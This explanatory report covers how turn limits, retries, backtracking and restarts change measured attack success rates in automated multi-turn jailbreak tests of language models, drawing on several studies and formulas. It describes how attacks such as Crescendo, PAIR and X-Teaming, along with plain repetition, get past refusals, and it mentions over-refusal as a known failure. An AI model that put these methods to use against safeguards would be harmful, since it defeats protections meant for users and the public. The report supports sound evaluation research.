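# How the Number of Conversation Turns Changes the Results of Automated Safety Tests

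## What is a turn budget, and what else does a red-teaming test limit?

A turn budget is the largest number of turns that a safety test allows in one conversation with an AI model. One turn is a message from the user plus the model's reply. These tests are a form of red-teaming, which means attacking a system on purpose to find its faults before others do. In automated red-teaming, a program, usually a second AI model, plays the attacker. It sends repeated messages to the model under test (the target) to try to get an answer that the target's developer trained it to withhold. The program could continue almost indefinitely, so the testing software sets limits, the best known of which is the turn budget.

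A large language model learns to continue text from an enormous amount of it, and some of what it learns would help a person build a weapon or run a fraud. Developers therefore train the model further on examples of good and bad answers, so that it declines dangerous requests and still helps with ordinary ones. This further training is called safety training or safety alignment, and a reply that declines a request is called a refusal. The training makes refusals more likely but does not guarantee them. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, warn that a model that refuses a harmful request once may still answer when the same request is repeated. An attack that gets past the refusals is called a jailbreak.

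Safety training can also make a model refuse harmless questions because they touch on a sensitive subject. Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, describe this over-refusal as a well-documented failure. The defence they propose can answer in full, answer with caution or decline, so testers have to decide whether a cautious, partly helpful reply counts as an answer or a refusal. Miah and colleagues also explain why tests use conversations. Better safety training and external filters have made single-message attacks less effective, at least against the strongest models, so attackers now spread a harmful request over several messages that each look innocent.

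### The test loop

A test begins with a list of goals, each describing one harmful thing that the target should not produce. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), for example, takes 159 goals from HarmBench, a public collection. The harness, the software that runs the test, puts each goal through the same loop. *MT-JailBench* runs several published attacks under common rules, and its description of the loop also fits most other tools.

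The attacker writes each message based on the goal, the conversation so far and the verdicts on earlier replies, though some attackers plan the whole sequence in advance and then follow it. The harness sends the message to the target along with the earlier conversation, and the target replies. In symbols, r_t = M(q_t | H_{t−1}), where r_t is the reply from the target M at turn t, q_t is the new message, and H_{t−1} is the history of all earlier messages and replies.

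The judge then compares the reply with the goal and returns a verdict. The judge can be a person, another model, or a simple rule, such as a search for stock refusal phrases. The verdict may be a yes or no, or a grade. On the five-point scale that Zhang and colleagues adapted from earlier attacks, 1 marks a refusal and 5 marks a full answer to the harmful request.

The harness's next step depends on the verdict. It can keep the exchange and continue to the next turn. It can retry, deleting the failed exchange and sending a different message at the same point, which developers often call backtracking. It can restart, dropping the conversation and opening a new one for the same goal. Or it can stop because the judge has recorded a success or the test has reached a limit.

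Tools differ in when they stop a conversation. The harness from LangWatch, which makes software for testing AI agents, can wait until a high score has held for two turns in a row. In *SEMA-Auto*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker that ends the conversation once it classes the target's reply as a success. Their sessions still have a turn budget and end when they reach it, even if the attacker hasn't finished.

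### Attack success rate

The usual result of such a test is the attack success rate, or ASR: the share of goals for which the judge records a success within the limits of the test. Nguyen and colleagues give the standard form. For n goals, with at most K replies collected for each,

ASR = (number of goals with at least one reply that the judge counts as a success) / n.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that the name "attack success rate" (ASR) is misleading, because it suggests the share of attacks that succeed, while the formula gives the share of goals for which at least one attack succeeds. Suppose a tester collects 50 replies for each of 100 goals, and exactly one reply is harmful for 40 of the goals and none are for the other 60. The ASR is 40%, although only 40 of the 5,000 replies, or 0.8%, were harmful.

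To study the turn budget one needs the ASR as a function of it. Write t_i for the turn at which the judge first records a success on goal i, and treat t_i as infinite if that never happens. Then

ASR(T) = (number of goals with t_i ≤ T) / n.

Suppose an attack succeeds on 20 of 100 goals at the first turn, 15 more by the third and another 10 by the fifth. Then ASR(1) is 20%, ASR(3) is 35% and ASR(5) is 45%. A tester who publishes "an attack success rate of 45%" has chosen to report ASR(5). If a success at any turn counts, a larger T can never lower the ASR for the same set of conversations.

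The number in a success-rate label can count either conversations or turns. *Not All Turns Matter* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports ASR@k, the share of goals for which at least one of k complete conversations succeeds. Each conversation may run to five turns, so its ASR@3 allows up to fifteen turns. Feng and colleagues report one rate for ten attempts and another for the first ten turns of a single attempt, and both labels contain a 10.

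### Five limits that go by the name of turns

Testers use "turns", or similar words such as "rounds" or "iterations", for at least five different quantities, and a test harness may cap any of them.

The turn budget itself limits the number of turns that the target can see. A language model does not retain earlier messages on its own, so the harness has to resend the earlier conversation with each new message. Promptfoo's *Multi-turn Jailbreaks Strategy*, a documentation page for a testing tool, describes this as the normal mode. The target has no record of the conversation beyond the text it receives.

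To retry after a refusal, the harness deletes the refused exchange from the target's conversation, which is called backtracking. The target then answers the next message as though it had never refused, while the attacker can keep the failed attempt on record and adjust to it. An attacker may have a record of six failures while the target's conversation contains none. Backtracking requires control over the transcript. Some products store the conversation themselves and accept only the newest message, and Promptfoo's *Goblin Multi-turn Strategy* turns backtracking off for these targets.

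Other attacks are designed to work without deleting turns. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building and testing agents, offers one method that returns to the last good turn after a refusal and another that keeps a single conversation and only adds to it. In an add-only conversation, a refusal stays in the conversation and uses up a turn, so five turns allow five attempts, while backtracking can fit many more attempts into the same five turns.

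An interaction is any single call to the target, including calls whose replies the harness later deletes. The total number of interactions is the simplest measure of how often the attacker got to try. Zhang and colleagues gave their framework separate limits for turns and interactions, because some attacks retry a turn repeatedly and a turn limit alone would not cap the number of calls.

A cap on restarts limits how many new conversations the attacker may open for one goal. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026), a study of whether AI agents assist with illicit tasks, defines its budget by the number of strategies the attacker may try and the number of turns allowed for each. If the attacker starts a new conversation for each strategy, a budget of four strategies with five turns each allows twenty turns in total, but no conversation can exceed five.

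Tool steps arise only with agents, which are models that can run code, search the web or send a payment by calling outside programs. After one message from the user, an agent may call a tool and read the result a dozen times before it replies, all within one turn. Counting these steps as turns makes the test look much longer than it was for the attacker, and may also lead to a misreading of how far the attack got. *GreyZone* (2026), which examines attacks on agent applications, cautions that a tool call can advance an attack without meeting its goal. In one case, the application's diagnostic feedback helped the attacker refine its request, but the application never revealed the credential the attacker was seeking.

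Some methods hold no conversation at all. An attacker can spend many rounds revising one message while the target receives each version as the opening of a new conversation. He and colleagues ran one such method, PAIR, for comparison. The attacker could query the target up to five times and revise its message after each reply, but the target never saw the earlier versions. In this report's terms, that is a turn budget of 1 with up to four restarts and five interactions. Promptfoo's *Iterative Jailbreaks Strategy* also refines a single prompt repeatedly, and the relevant setting counts "iterations". A reader who sees "five rounds" in a paper could easily picture a five-turn conversation in which the target gradually becomes more compliant, when the target actually received five separate opening messages.

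### One run, counted five ways

A hypothetical run shows how much the counts can differ. The harness allows five turns per conversation, and the target is an agent that makes three tool calls before every reply. In the first conversation, the attacker keeps three turns, deletes two refused exchanges, and restarts without success. In the second, it keeps two turns, deletes three exchanges, and restarts again. In the third, it deletes one exchange and keeps five turns, and the judge records a success on the fifth kept turn.

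| Count | Conversation 1 | Conversation 2 | Conversation 3 | Whole run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns the target can see | 3 | 2 | 5 | 5 at most (10 in all) |
| Retries (deleted exchanges) | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| Interactions | 5 | 5 | 6 | 16 |
| Restarts | none | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Tool steps | 15 | 15 | 18 | 48 |

A tester could accurately describe this as a test of "5 turns", since no conversation ran longer, or as a test of "more than 10 calls". The successful conversation had five turns, the attacker deleted six exchanges, and the two abandoned conversations kept five turns between them, which adds up to 16 calls.

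The transcript may not show the refused attempts either. In an example from the documentation of PyRIT, Microsoft's red-teaming tool, the code has a separate option for including deleted conversations in the printed result. Without them, a reader of the successful conversation above would see five turns and no refusals.

The choice of cap also changes the verdict on the run. If the only cap is five turns, the run counts as a success. If the test also has a cap of 10 interactions, the harness stops the run at the end of the second conversation and records a failure. Zhang and colleagues combined these two kinds of limit when they tested attacks under two settings that both allow five turns, one with 10 interactions and the other with 50. ASR(T) therefore has a definite meaning only if the other limits stay fixed while T varies, because "ASR(5)" alone doesn't specify how many tries went into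 those five turns.

### Why the budget is a hidden variable

Here, "hidden variable" loosely means a quantity that affects a measured result but isn't reported with it. There is good evidence that the budget affects the result. Zhang and colleagues found that limits on turns, retries, interactions and strategies changed both the success rates of published attacks and their ranking. Nguyen and colleagues object to publishing a success rate at only one budget, because doing so hides how much of the success came from additional attempts, parallel searches and the stopping rule.

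The evidence that testers don't report the turn budget is less direct. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed the literature and found that papers frequently define ASR ambiguously and often omit the computation from the code they release. They criticize the calculation as a whole, and the turn limit is only one part of it. But the limit is easy to omit, because a tester who keeps a tool's default setting may never have thought of it as a choice.

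The same method name can refer to different budgets, even in papers that disclose all their settings. In tests by He and colleagues, PAIR could make up to five queries per goal. Nguyen and colleagues ran it as three parallel searches of up to three rounds each, which allows up to nine replies. For Crescendo, an attack that escalates gradually, He and colleagues allowed five turns and one backtrack, whereas the more generous setting of Zhang and colleagues allowed five turns and up to ten retries at each turn. Either group could accurately write "Crescendo, 5 turns". A summary that gives only the method's name and success rate omits these differences.

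Chouldechova and colleagues count such constraints and resources as part of the threat model, which states who the attacker is, what they want and what they have to work with. They liken comparing attack success rates measured under different limits to a drug trial that compares two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another. A medical reader would reject that comparison at once because the number of years is part of the measure's name, but the name "attack success rate" includes no such number.

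## How does the measured harm rate change as more turns are allowed?

In most tests that report results turn by turn, the harm rate rises quickly over the first few turns and then more slowly. The level at which it plateaus varies widely between tests, and a few tests show a different pattern. A plateau does not show that the model is safe.

The largest of these tests was a by-product of other research. Ozmen and Majumdar (2026), in *PSYCHOPASS*, wanted to know whether a monitor could recognise an attack early from the way a conversation moves. To find out, they ran 7,525 automated attack conversations against four open-weight models, meaning models whose trained parameters anyone can download. Each conversation could run for eight turns, with up to two retries. The goals came from three public collections, with two conversations per goal, which works out at roughly 940 goals if every target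 received all of them. A model called gpt-oss-120b scored each reply between 0 and 1, and a score above 0.8 counted as a success. (The same model was one of the four targets, so it graded some of its own replies.)

The attacks succeeded in 69.6% of conversations, and the successful ones took 3.3 turns on average. The rate was 48% for gpt-oss-120b, 69% for Llama-3.1-8B, 80% for Mistral-Small-3.2 and 81% for Qwen-2.5-7B. These rates are per conversation, while ASR is per goal. Each goal had two conversations, so the ASR for the same runs must be at least as high.

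With a limit of five turns instead of eight, the success rate would have been 61% instead of 69.6%, assuming the attacker behaved the same way. Of the 2,926 conversations that reached the sixth turn, 21.9%, or about 641, ended in success at the sixth, seventh or eighth. Subtracting those from the total of about 5,237 successes leaves about 4,596 within the first five turns, which is 61% of all conversations. However, an attacker that knew it had only five turns might have moved faster.

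The slowdown is clearer in the hazard, the chance that the first success comes at a given turn if none has come before. If 39% of conversations have no success in the first five turns, the average hazard over those turns is 1 − 0.39^(1/5), or about 17% per turn. Of those conversations, 78% also had no success in the next three turns, which gives an average hazard of 1 − 0.78^(1/3), or about 8% per turn. The hazard roughly halved but stayed well above zero.

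### Stronger models and other attackers

Those four targets are much less capable than the strongest models. *LLM-Based Persuasion Enables Guardrail Override in Frontier LLMs* (Nogueira, Almeida and colleagues, 2026) provides a curve for more capable ones. It tested Claude Opus 4.7, Qwen3.5-397B and Grok 4.20, which were frontier models when the study appeared in May 2026 but are no longer the newest. Each model attacked all three, including itself, which made nine pairings. The attacker tried to get the target to write a persuasive essay against a scientific or historical consensus, on one of six topics ranging from flat-earth theory to Holocaust denial. Each pairing had ten conversations per topic, for a total of 540. Every conversation lasted exactly five turns, without retries, and Qwen3.5-397B judged whether any of the target's five replies contained the essay.

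The target had written the essay in 6% of conversations by the first turn, 22% by the second and 26% by the third. The last two turns together added only two or three points, bringing the total to 155 conversations, or 28.7%. The hazard, meaning the share of conversations still without an essay that produced one at a given turn, was about 6% at the first turn, 17% at the second, 5% at the third and 2% at each of the last two. The rate flattened at the end partly because the attacker's instructions reserved the fifth turn for requesting a final version, which left little room for a new approach.

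Three papers that mainly present attacks also report how success rates changed as the attacks were allowed to run longer. Guo, Oroojlooy and colleagues (2025), in *Tree-Based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks*, found a harmful reply at the first turn in 26.1% of dialogues and at the fourth in 60%, with no further rise at the fifth. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AMT-X*, limited their attack by stage instead of by turn. As they allowed more stages, its success rate rose from 28.6% to 35.7% and then to 97.6%, with no further change when they allowed the last stage. Novikova, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Remember, Retry*, tested several attackers with as many as 20 calls per run and found that most attackers' success rates leveled off early. Final rates against GPT-4o ranged from 6.7% to 42.2% on one set of goals.

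| Study | Targets | Goals | Limit per conversation | Retries | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozmen and Majumdar | 4 open-weight models | about 940 | 8 turns | 2 | gpt-oss-120b |
| Nogueira and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.7, Qwen3.5-397B, Grok 4.20 | 6 | 5 turns | none | Qwen3.5-397B |
| Guo and colleagues | 12 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet | 200 | 5 turns | none | GPT-4o, top score only |
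| Shen and colleagues | 6 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7 | 15 turns | one turn of slack | panel of three models |
| Novikova and colleagues | 6 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 105 | 20 calls | up to 10, for some attackers | CompassJudge-32B |

Comparing the heights of these curves would be a mistake, because the judges alone could account for large differences. Zhang and colleagues found that measured success changes substantially with the judge, since judges draw the line between partial progress and success in different places.

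The curves also differ in what they measure. Most are cumulative, like ASR(T), but Guo and colleagues report the share of dialogues with a harmful reply at each individual turn, which can fall from one turn to the next. Feng and colleagues use "≤T" to distinguish a cumulative rate from their standard rate, which scores only the last reply.

### The same model before and after safety training

Comparing two versions of a model on one test avoids most of these problems. In *SaFeR-Steer*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained two models that accept images and text, Qwen2.5-VL-3B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on conversations in which the attacker adapts to the model's replies. They tested the original and trained versions on 3,227 dialogues of one to ten turns, in which the risk can appear at any turn after a safe opening. GPT-5-nano scored each reply from −3 (extremely harmful) to 3 (an ideal safe answer).

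Hu and colleagues report survival, the share of dialogues in which no reply has yet failed. It is the cumulative failure rate turned upside down, so a survival of 80% at turn ten means that 20% have failed by then. (They use Kaplan–Meier estimation, which allows for dialogues that end before the tenth turn.)

The survival rate depends on what counts as a failure. By default, a reply fails if it scores below 2. The judge's instructions give a bare refusal a 0 and a plain "No" without an alternative a 1, so the default counts some curt but harmless replies as failures. With the threshold at 0, only replies that the judge considers at least mildly harmful fail. Ten-turn survival rose from 4% before training to 71% after under the default, and from 9% to 80% with the threshold at 0. Both increases are large, but the second pair of figures is the one to compare with an attack success rate, because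 it counts only harmful replies as failures.

Training raised survival over eight turns from 6% to 68% for the 3B model and from 13% to 71% for the 7B model. Assuming the 3B model's hazard was the same at every turn, it fell from about 30% per turn to about 5%.

The training and test dialogues were generated by the same process, which probably makes the trained model look better than it is. Hu and colleagues therefore also ran the 3B model on SafeMT, another group's benchmark that reports success separately for dialogues of different lengths. The last column below is simple arithmetic on their results.

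| Dialogue length | ASR before training | ASR after training | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 turns | 25.55% | 6.15% | 76% |
| 4 turns | 41.85% | 16.65% | 60% |
| 6 turns | 38.40% | 17.65% | 54% |
| 8 turns | 33.50% | 20.75% | 38% |

The measured benefit of training was much smaller when the test dialogues were longer. Training reduced successful attacks by three quarters in two-turn dialogues, but by well under half in eight-turn dialogues.

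The original model's rate peaks at four turns and then declines. The rate can fall because each row of the table covers a different set of dialogues, so the results aren't cumulative. The decline therefore doesn't show that a conversation becomes safer after its fourth turn. Perhaps the longer dialogues in this benchmark are less effective as attacks.

### Why the curve flattens

A steep rise followed by a slowdown fits the results from Ozmen and Majumdar and from Nogueira and colleagues fairly well. It doesn't fit the attack by Shen and colleagues, whose success rate barely moved at one step and nearly tripled at the next, or the trained model on SafeMT, where success was still rising at eight turns. The rates for the original models in Hu and colleagues' own test do flatten out eventually, but mostly because hardly any dialogues are left that could still fail.

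Where the slowdown appears, the simplest explanation is that some goals are easier than others. Suppose a test has 100 goals, and at every turn the attack has a 50% chance of succeeding on each of 50 goals and a 2% chance on each of the other 50. The expected ASR is then 26% after one turn, 51% after four and 57% after eight. On a chart this looks like a plateau from about the fourth turn, because the attack has already succeeded on most of the easy goals and the later turns are spent almost entirely on the hard ones. Each remaining goal is still as vulnerable at turn eight as it was at turn one.

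Real tests mix easy and hard cases in the same way. In Nogueira and colleagues' tests, the target wrote the creationist essay in 53 of 90 conversations and the Holocaust-denial essay in one of 90. Ozmen and Majumdar pooled four targets with very different success rates. If each target had an equal share of the conversations, gpt-oss-120b, the most resistant model, would account for about 43% of the failures, so the late turns in the pooled data are weighted towards it. Their falling hazard therefore does not prove that any one model became harder to attack as the conversation went on.

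The rise at the start has more than one possible cause too, since each extra turn also gives the attacker another attempt.

### Does a plateau mean that the target is robust?

A plateau in the harm rate could mean that the target would resist any further attack, or only that this attacker had no better attacks to try. We can't tell which from a single curve, but running several attackers against the same target can at least partly separate the two explanations.

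Nogueira and colleagues varied the attacker, and this made a large difference. Against Claude Opus 4.7, five turns produced the essay in 30% of conversations when Grok 4.20 was the attacker, 58% when it was Qwen3.5-397B and 65% when it was a second copy of Opus. Testing with Grok alone would have made Opus look more than twice as resistant as testing with the second copy of Opus alone. The final rates that Novikova and colleagues measured against GPT-4o differ even more between attackers. They also found that some of their runs stalled because of the rule their software used to keep or discard turns, not because of the target's safety training.

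Nogueira and colleagues found that some of their zero rates, including Qwen's on Holocaust denial and on racial differences in intelligence, arose because the attacking model declined to argue for the essay. A harness that records only whether the target produced the essay would count those conversations as successful resistance.

Still, the target clearly matters. Grok was the hardest target for each of the three attackers, followed by Qwen and then Opus. Hu and colleagues also found that the failure rate on the same benchmark fell sharply after training. A plateau can therefore support a comparison between targets that faced the same attacker. It is much weaker evidence that a target is safe in absolute terms, because a better attacker may raise the measured harm rate again. If several quite different attackers plateau at about the same level, the evidence for robustness is stronger, but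 only for the kinds of attack tested.

The plateau isn't completely flat. In Ozmen and Majumdar's data, more than a fifth of the attacks that had failed for five turns succeeded in the next three. If the hazard had stayed at 8% per turn, nearly half of the attacks that hadn't succeeded by turn eight would have succeeded in the next eight turns. Nobody ran those turns, and the hazard might well have kept falling, but a test that stops at eight turns can't rule out a substantial further rise.

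There is little evidence from longer conversations. Novikova and colleagues allowed two of their attackers 20 turns in a single conversation, but their targets were models from the GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 generations. Nogueira and colleagues tested more recent models, but they report the harm rate only up to five turns. None of these studies reports a turn-by-turn harm rate beyond ten turns for current frontier models.

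### Average turns to success

Many papers summarise the effect of turns as the average number of turns to success. This average leaves out every conversation in which the attack never succeeded. Those conversations provide the most evidence of the target's resistance, so the average is not a reliable measure of how long the target resists.

In Shen and colleagues' results, GPT-4.1 gave way on all seven goals, after 3.6 turns on average. GPT-5.2 gave way on six, after 3.0 turns on average, and resisted on the seventh until the limit of 15 turns. GPT-5.2 was the only one of the six target models to resist any attack in that run, but its average turns to success makes it look weaker than GPT-4.1 because that average leaves out the failed attempt. If the failed attempt counts as 15 turns, GPT-5.2's average rises to 4.7 and the order reverses.

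The average number of turns to a success also depends on the turn budget. A test with a budget of five turns can't record a success at turn seven, so a larger budget adds later successes and raises the average. In Ozmen and Majumdar's data, successes averaged 3.3 turns under a budget of eight. Leaving out those that came after the fifth turn would lower the average to between 2.6 and 3.0, even though the target hadn't changed.

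Counting each failure as the full budget, as in the corrected figure for GPT-5.2, brings the failures back in but creates another problem. The average then becomes

average turns used = p × s + (1 − p) × T,

where p is the success rate, s is the average length of the successful conversations and T is the turn budget. For Ozmen and Majumdar this gives 0.696 × 3.3 + 0.304 × 8, or about 4.7 turns. With a budget of 20 and no further successes, the same formula gives 8.4. The target would have resisted more turns in the second case, but most of the increase reflects how long the tester was willing to continue.

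Average turn counts are hard to interpret without the success rate. *Visual Exclusivity Attacks* (2026) reports averages of three to four turns on open models and five to eight on Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, with a limit of ten. The second set of averages could be higher because successful attacks took longer, because more attacks failed and ran to the limit, or both.

### When the length gives away the result

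Most harnesses stop a conversation as soon as the judge records a success, which saves money but makes the conversation's length depend on its outcome. In Ozmen and Majumdar's test, every failed conversation lasted exactly eight turns, and every conversation that ended sooner was a success. Grouping the transcripts by length would therefore show a success rate of 100% at every length from one to seven turns and a much lower rate at eight. The stopping rule alone would produce this pattern, which could be mistaken for evidence that long conversations are safe.

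Ozmen and Majumdar ran into this problem themselves. They trained simple classifiers to distinguish successful attacks from failed ones, using measurements of how each conversation moved from topic to topic. They scored the classifiers by AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure (0.5 for guessing, 1 for perfect ranking). The classifiers reached 0.991, which would be remarkable for an early-warning system.

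The classifiers relied mostly on the number of turns. Removing the turn count did not change the AUROC, because the classifiers used another measurement instead, the total distance a conversation had travelled, which also grows with every turn. When the data was limited to conversations of at least six turns, each cut to its first six, the AUROC dropped to between 0.65 and 0.70.

They also estimated how much of the original result came from length. If the measurements follow bell curves, an AUROC corresponds to a distance between the two groups, in units of their spread. An AUROC of 0.991 corresponds to a distance of 3.35, and 0.700 to 0.74. If length and shape are independent, the squares of their contributions add up, so shape accounts for 0.74² out of 3.35², or about 5%, and length for the other 95%. The assumptions are rough, but only a very large error would change the conclusion.

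Cutting conversations to equal length also has a drawback. The 2,926 conversations in the second experiment exclude every attack that succeeded in the first five turns, which is nearly nine tenths of all successes. The experiment therefore compares only late successes with failures, and its results may not apply to the quick successes that make up most of the harm rate. Ozmen and Majumdar recommend reporting results both with and without equal lengths, so that readers can see how much the results depend on length.

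Another solution is to run every conversation for the same number of turns, even if it has already succeeded. Nogueira and colleagues did this, so the length of their transcripts does not depend on the outcome. This method requires more calls to the target. A target can also produce the essay at the second turn and retract it by the fifth, so the tester has to decide whether that conversation still counts as a success.

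## Does the harm rate rise because of the conversation or because of the extra attempts?

When a test allows five turns instead of one, the target responds to a longer conversation and the attacker has four more chances to get a harmful reply. The evidence suggests that both differences raise the measured harm rate, but few testers have tried to separate their effects.

The first explanation is that the accumulated conversation changes how the target behaves. The target's earlier replies are part of its input, so after several cooperative exchanges it may answer a request it would have declined at the start.

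The second explanation is that the earlier exchanges have no effect, and each extra turn is just another attempt. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model that refuses a request once may answer the same request the next time.

A third possibility is that the attacker learns from a refusal and writes a better message next time. This takes several attempts, but the target doesn't have to see the earlier ones.

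The answer affects what a developer should do. If the conversation itself raises the harm rate, it makes sense to train the model on long dialogues, or to end conversations that drift towards a harmful subject. If the extra attempts raise it, ending a conversation does little, because the attacker can open a new one and ask again.

### What repetition does on its own

Suppose that each attempt at a goal succeeds with probability p, whatever happened in the attempts before it. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and K attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^K. The chance of at least one success is therefore

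ASR(K) = 1 − (1 − p)^K.

If each attempt has a 5% chance of success (p = 0.05), ten independent attempts (K = 10) will succeed at least once on 1 − 0.95^10, or 40%, of goals, even without a conversation. Chouldechova and colleagues give a more extreme case, a published attack that collected 392 replies for each prompt. With that many tries, a prompt with a 1% chance of success per reply succeeds at least once 98% of the time.

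Real goals are not equally difficult, so the formula has to be averaged over them:

ASR(K) = 1 − (1/n) × Σ (1 − p_i)^K,

where p_i is the chance of success on goal i and n is the number of goals. Suppose that half the goals have no chance of success and the other half have a chance of 10%. The average is still 5%, but the ASR after ten attempts is 33% instead of 40%, and the gap keeps growing.

| Attempts | Every goal at 5% | Half at 0%, half at 10% |
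|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 20% |
| 10 | 40% | 33% |
| 20 | 64% | 44% |
| 50 | 92% | 50% |

If some goals have a higher chance of success per attempt than others, the attack success rate (ASR) after two or more attempts is always lower than if every goal had the average chance. This is because the easier goals tend to succeed early, so the extra attempts mostly go to the hard ones.

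In *MultiBreak*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran scripted multi-turn conversations up to ten times each. On the first try against GPT-4.1-mini, scripts from two older collections, RedQueen and CoSafe, succeeded 58% and 55% of the time. After ten tries, 93% of the RedQueen scripts had succeeded at least once, but only 66% of the CoSafe scripts had. The scripts did not get longer between tries, so the whole increase came from repetition.

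A single-attempt rate is therefore a poor guide to what a persistent attacker would achieve. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, address this by modelling how the chances of success vary, using a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. From 100 samples, they predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method.

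If every goal keeps the same chance of success on each attempt, the hazard across all goals can stay level or fall, but it can't rise, because the easy goals drop out first. The falling hazards in most turn-by-turn results are therefore consistent with repetition alone. In the persuasive-essay test by Nogueira and colleagues, however, the hazard rose between the first turn and the second, which repetition alone can't explain. The change could equally have been in the target's willingness or in the attacker's message.

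### Fifty tries at the same prompt

Chouldechova and colleagues tested repetition using 160 prompts from another group's comparison of jailbreaks. They sent each prompt to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times, unaltered and without any earlier conversation. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its words, to 2.0, which is high. At a temperature of zero, the model gives nearly the same reply every time, so repeating a prompt makes a success almost no more likely. For 83% of the prompts, the judge counted at least one of the 50 replies as a success.

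In the earlier comparison, the best of 17 purpose-built jailbreaks reached 88% on this model with about 50 tries, and most of the others stayed below 60%. Repeating the same request did about as well as the best jailbreak, at 83%. The two groups used different judges, so these figures aren't strictly comparable.

Llama 2 7B Chat dates from 2023, so its 83% result doesn't show how often a current model would comply. Many of the prompts also weren't really harmful. One asked the model to explain how adult websites charge for subscriptions, and Chouldechova and colleagues considered only one of the ten prompts on political activities a clear violation of OpenAI's usage policy. Even so, an attack that gets 50 tries has to do better than 50 plain requests before anyone can credit its success to the method.

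A second experiment shows how repeated attempts can change a result even when the average success rate barely changes. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 100 prompts to the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2 Chat under 49 sampling settings and collected 49 replies per prompt under each setting. The success rate for a single reply stayed near 20% under all but the most random settings, while the share of prompts with at least one success in 49 replies rose steadily as the settings became more random. More randomness lowered the chance of success for many prompts, but it also gave a small chance to prompts that had almost none before, which was often enough to produce at least one success in 49 tries.

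### More attempts under the same turn limit

Those experiments involved no attacker, but Zhang and colleagues measured what extra attempts add to actual multi-turn attacks. They ran five published methods (Crescendo, CoA, ActorBreaker, FITD and X-Teaming) on 159 goals against four targets, and Qwen-2.5-32B wrote the messages for all of them. They used two settings that each allowed five turns per conversation, one with up to 50 interactions per goal and the other with up to 10.

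The larger allowance differed by method. X-Teaming could try ten plans instead of one, starting a new conversation whenever a plan failed, and ActorBreaker could try five. Crescendo could not restart in either setting, but it could retry each turn ten times instead of three. CoA and FITD could prepare three message sequences instead of one and make more attempts at individual messages.

The table gives the success rate with 50 interactions, followed by the rate with 10, in per cent.

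| Method | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Llama-3-70B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 74.2 → 79.3 | 24.1 → 24.8 | 72.3 → 73.0 | 61.0 → 57.9 |
| CoA | 92.5 → 80.5 | 81.1 → 45.9 | 97.5 → 84.3 | 83.7 → 62.9 |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8 → 30.8 | 35.2 → 15.1 | 59.8 → 23.9 | 52.2 → 25.2 |
| FITD | 86.8 → 79.3 | 71.1 → 65.4 | 92.5 → 92.5 | 93.1 → 88.7 |
| X-Teaming | 87.9 → 71.7 | 56.6 → 31.8 | 89.9 → 69.2 | 76.6 → 45.3 |

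On GPT-5, X-Teaming fell from 56.6% to 31.8%, while Crescendo stayed near 24%. With the larger budget X-Teaming looks more than twice as effective as Crescendo, and with the smaller one it leads by seven points. ActorBreaker and Crescendo even change places on GPT-5. (These three methods share a judge. CoA and FITD use more lenient ones, so their rates can't be set against the other three.)

The turn budget was the same in both settings, so none of these differences comes from allowing longer conversations. The experiment isolates the effect of retries and restarts. It doesn't test whether a sixth turn would have helped, so it isn't evidence that longer conversations are more dangerous. A minor complication is that an attack that retries often can use up ten interactions before it reaches its fifth turn, so some conversations in the smaller setting may have ended early.

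Restarts seem to have mattered more than retries. X-Teaming's average across the four targets fell 23 points when it lost its restarts and most of its interactions, although its retry limit stayed the same. Crescendo's average barely changed when it lost most of its retries, but it retries only after an outright refusal, so it may rarely have needed them. Its rate on GPT-4o rose five points with fewer interactions, probably by chance, which gives an idea of how much these rates vary between runs.

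Restarts raised the success rate less than equal, independent attempts would have. Against GPT-5, X-Teaming succeeded on 31.8% of the goals with 10 interactions and 56.6% with 50. If 50 interactions amounted to five independent attempts, each with the same chance on every goal, the expected success rate would be 1 − 0.682^5, or 85%. Some goals were evidently much harder than others, and a new plan often failed where the last one had.

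Zhang and colleagues also ran full attacks up to 15 times per goal, dropping each goal once an attack had succeeded on it. One version used a different prepared plan for each run, while the other kept the same general plan and relied on random variation in the messages. Both versions reached similar totals, and all 15 runs failed on some goals. Since every run was a new conversation with the same turn limit, the rise again came from trying more often.

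### The same content in one message or several

A more direct way to look for an effect of the conversation is to send the same request both as one message and over several turns. Gibbs, Kosak-Hine and colleagues (2024) did this in *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* with eight models from the GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 families, all now old. They split each single-message prompt into several messages, changed almost nothing else, and labelled the replies by hand. The single-message prompts succeeded 21.0% of the time and the split ones 24.1%.

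The average difference was small, but individual models showed larger differences in opposite directions. For Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% of the successful prompts worked only when sent over several messages, and 8.3% worked only as a single message. For GPT-3.5, a third of the successful prompts worked only as a single message, and none worked only over several.

Gibbs and colleagues conclude that the two forms expose different weaknesses, but chance alone can produce a lot of disagreement. If every prompt had a 50% chance of succeeding in each form, two thirds of the prompts that succeeded at all would succeed in only one. The lopsided split for Opus is harder to explain by chance, though those percentages could come from as few as 12 successful prompts. Running each form several times would have shown whether the disagreement was due to chance.

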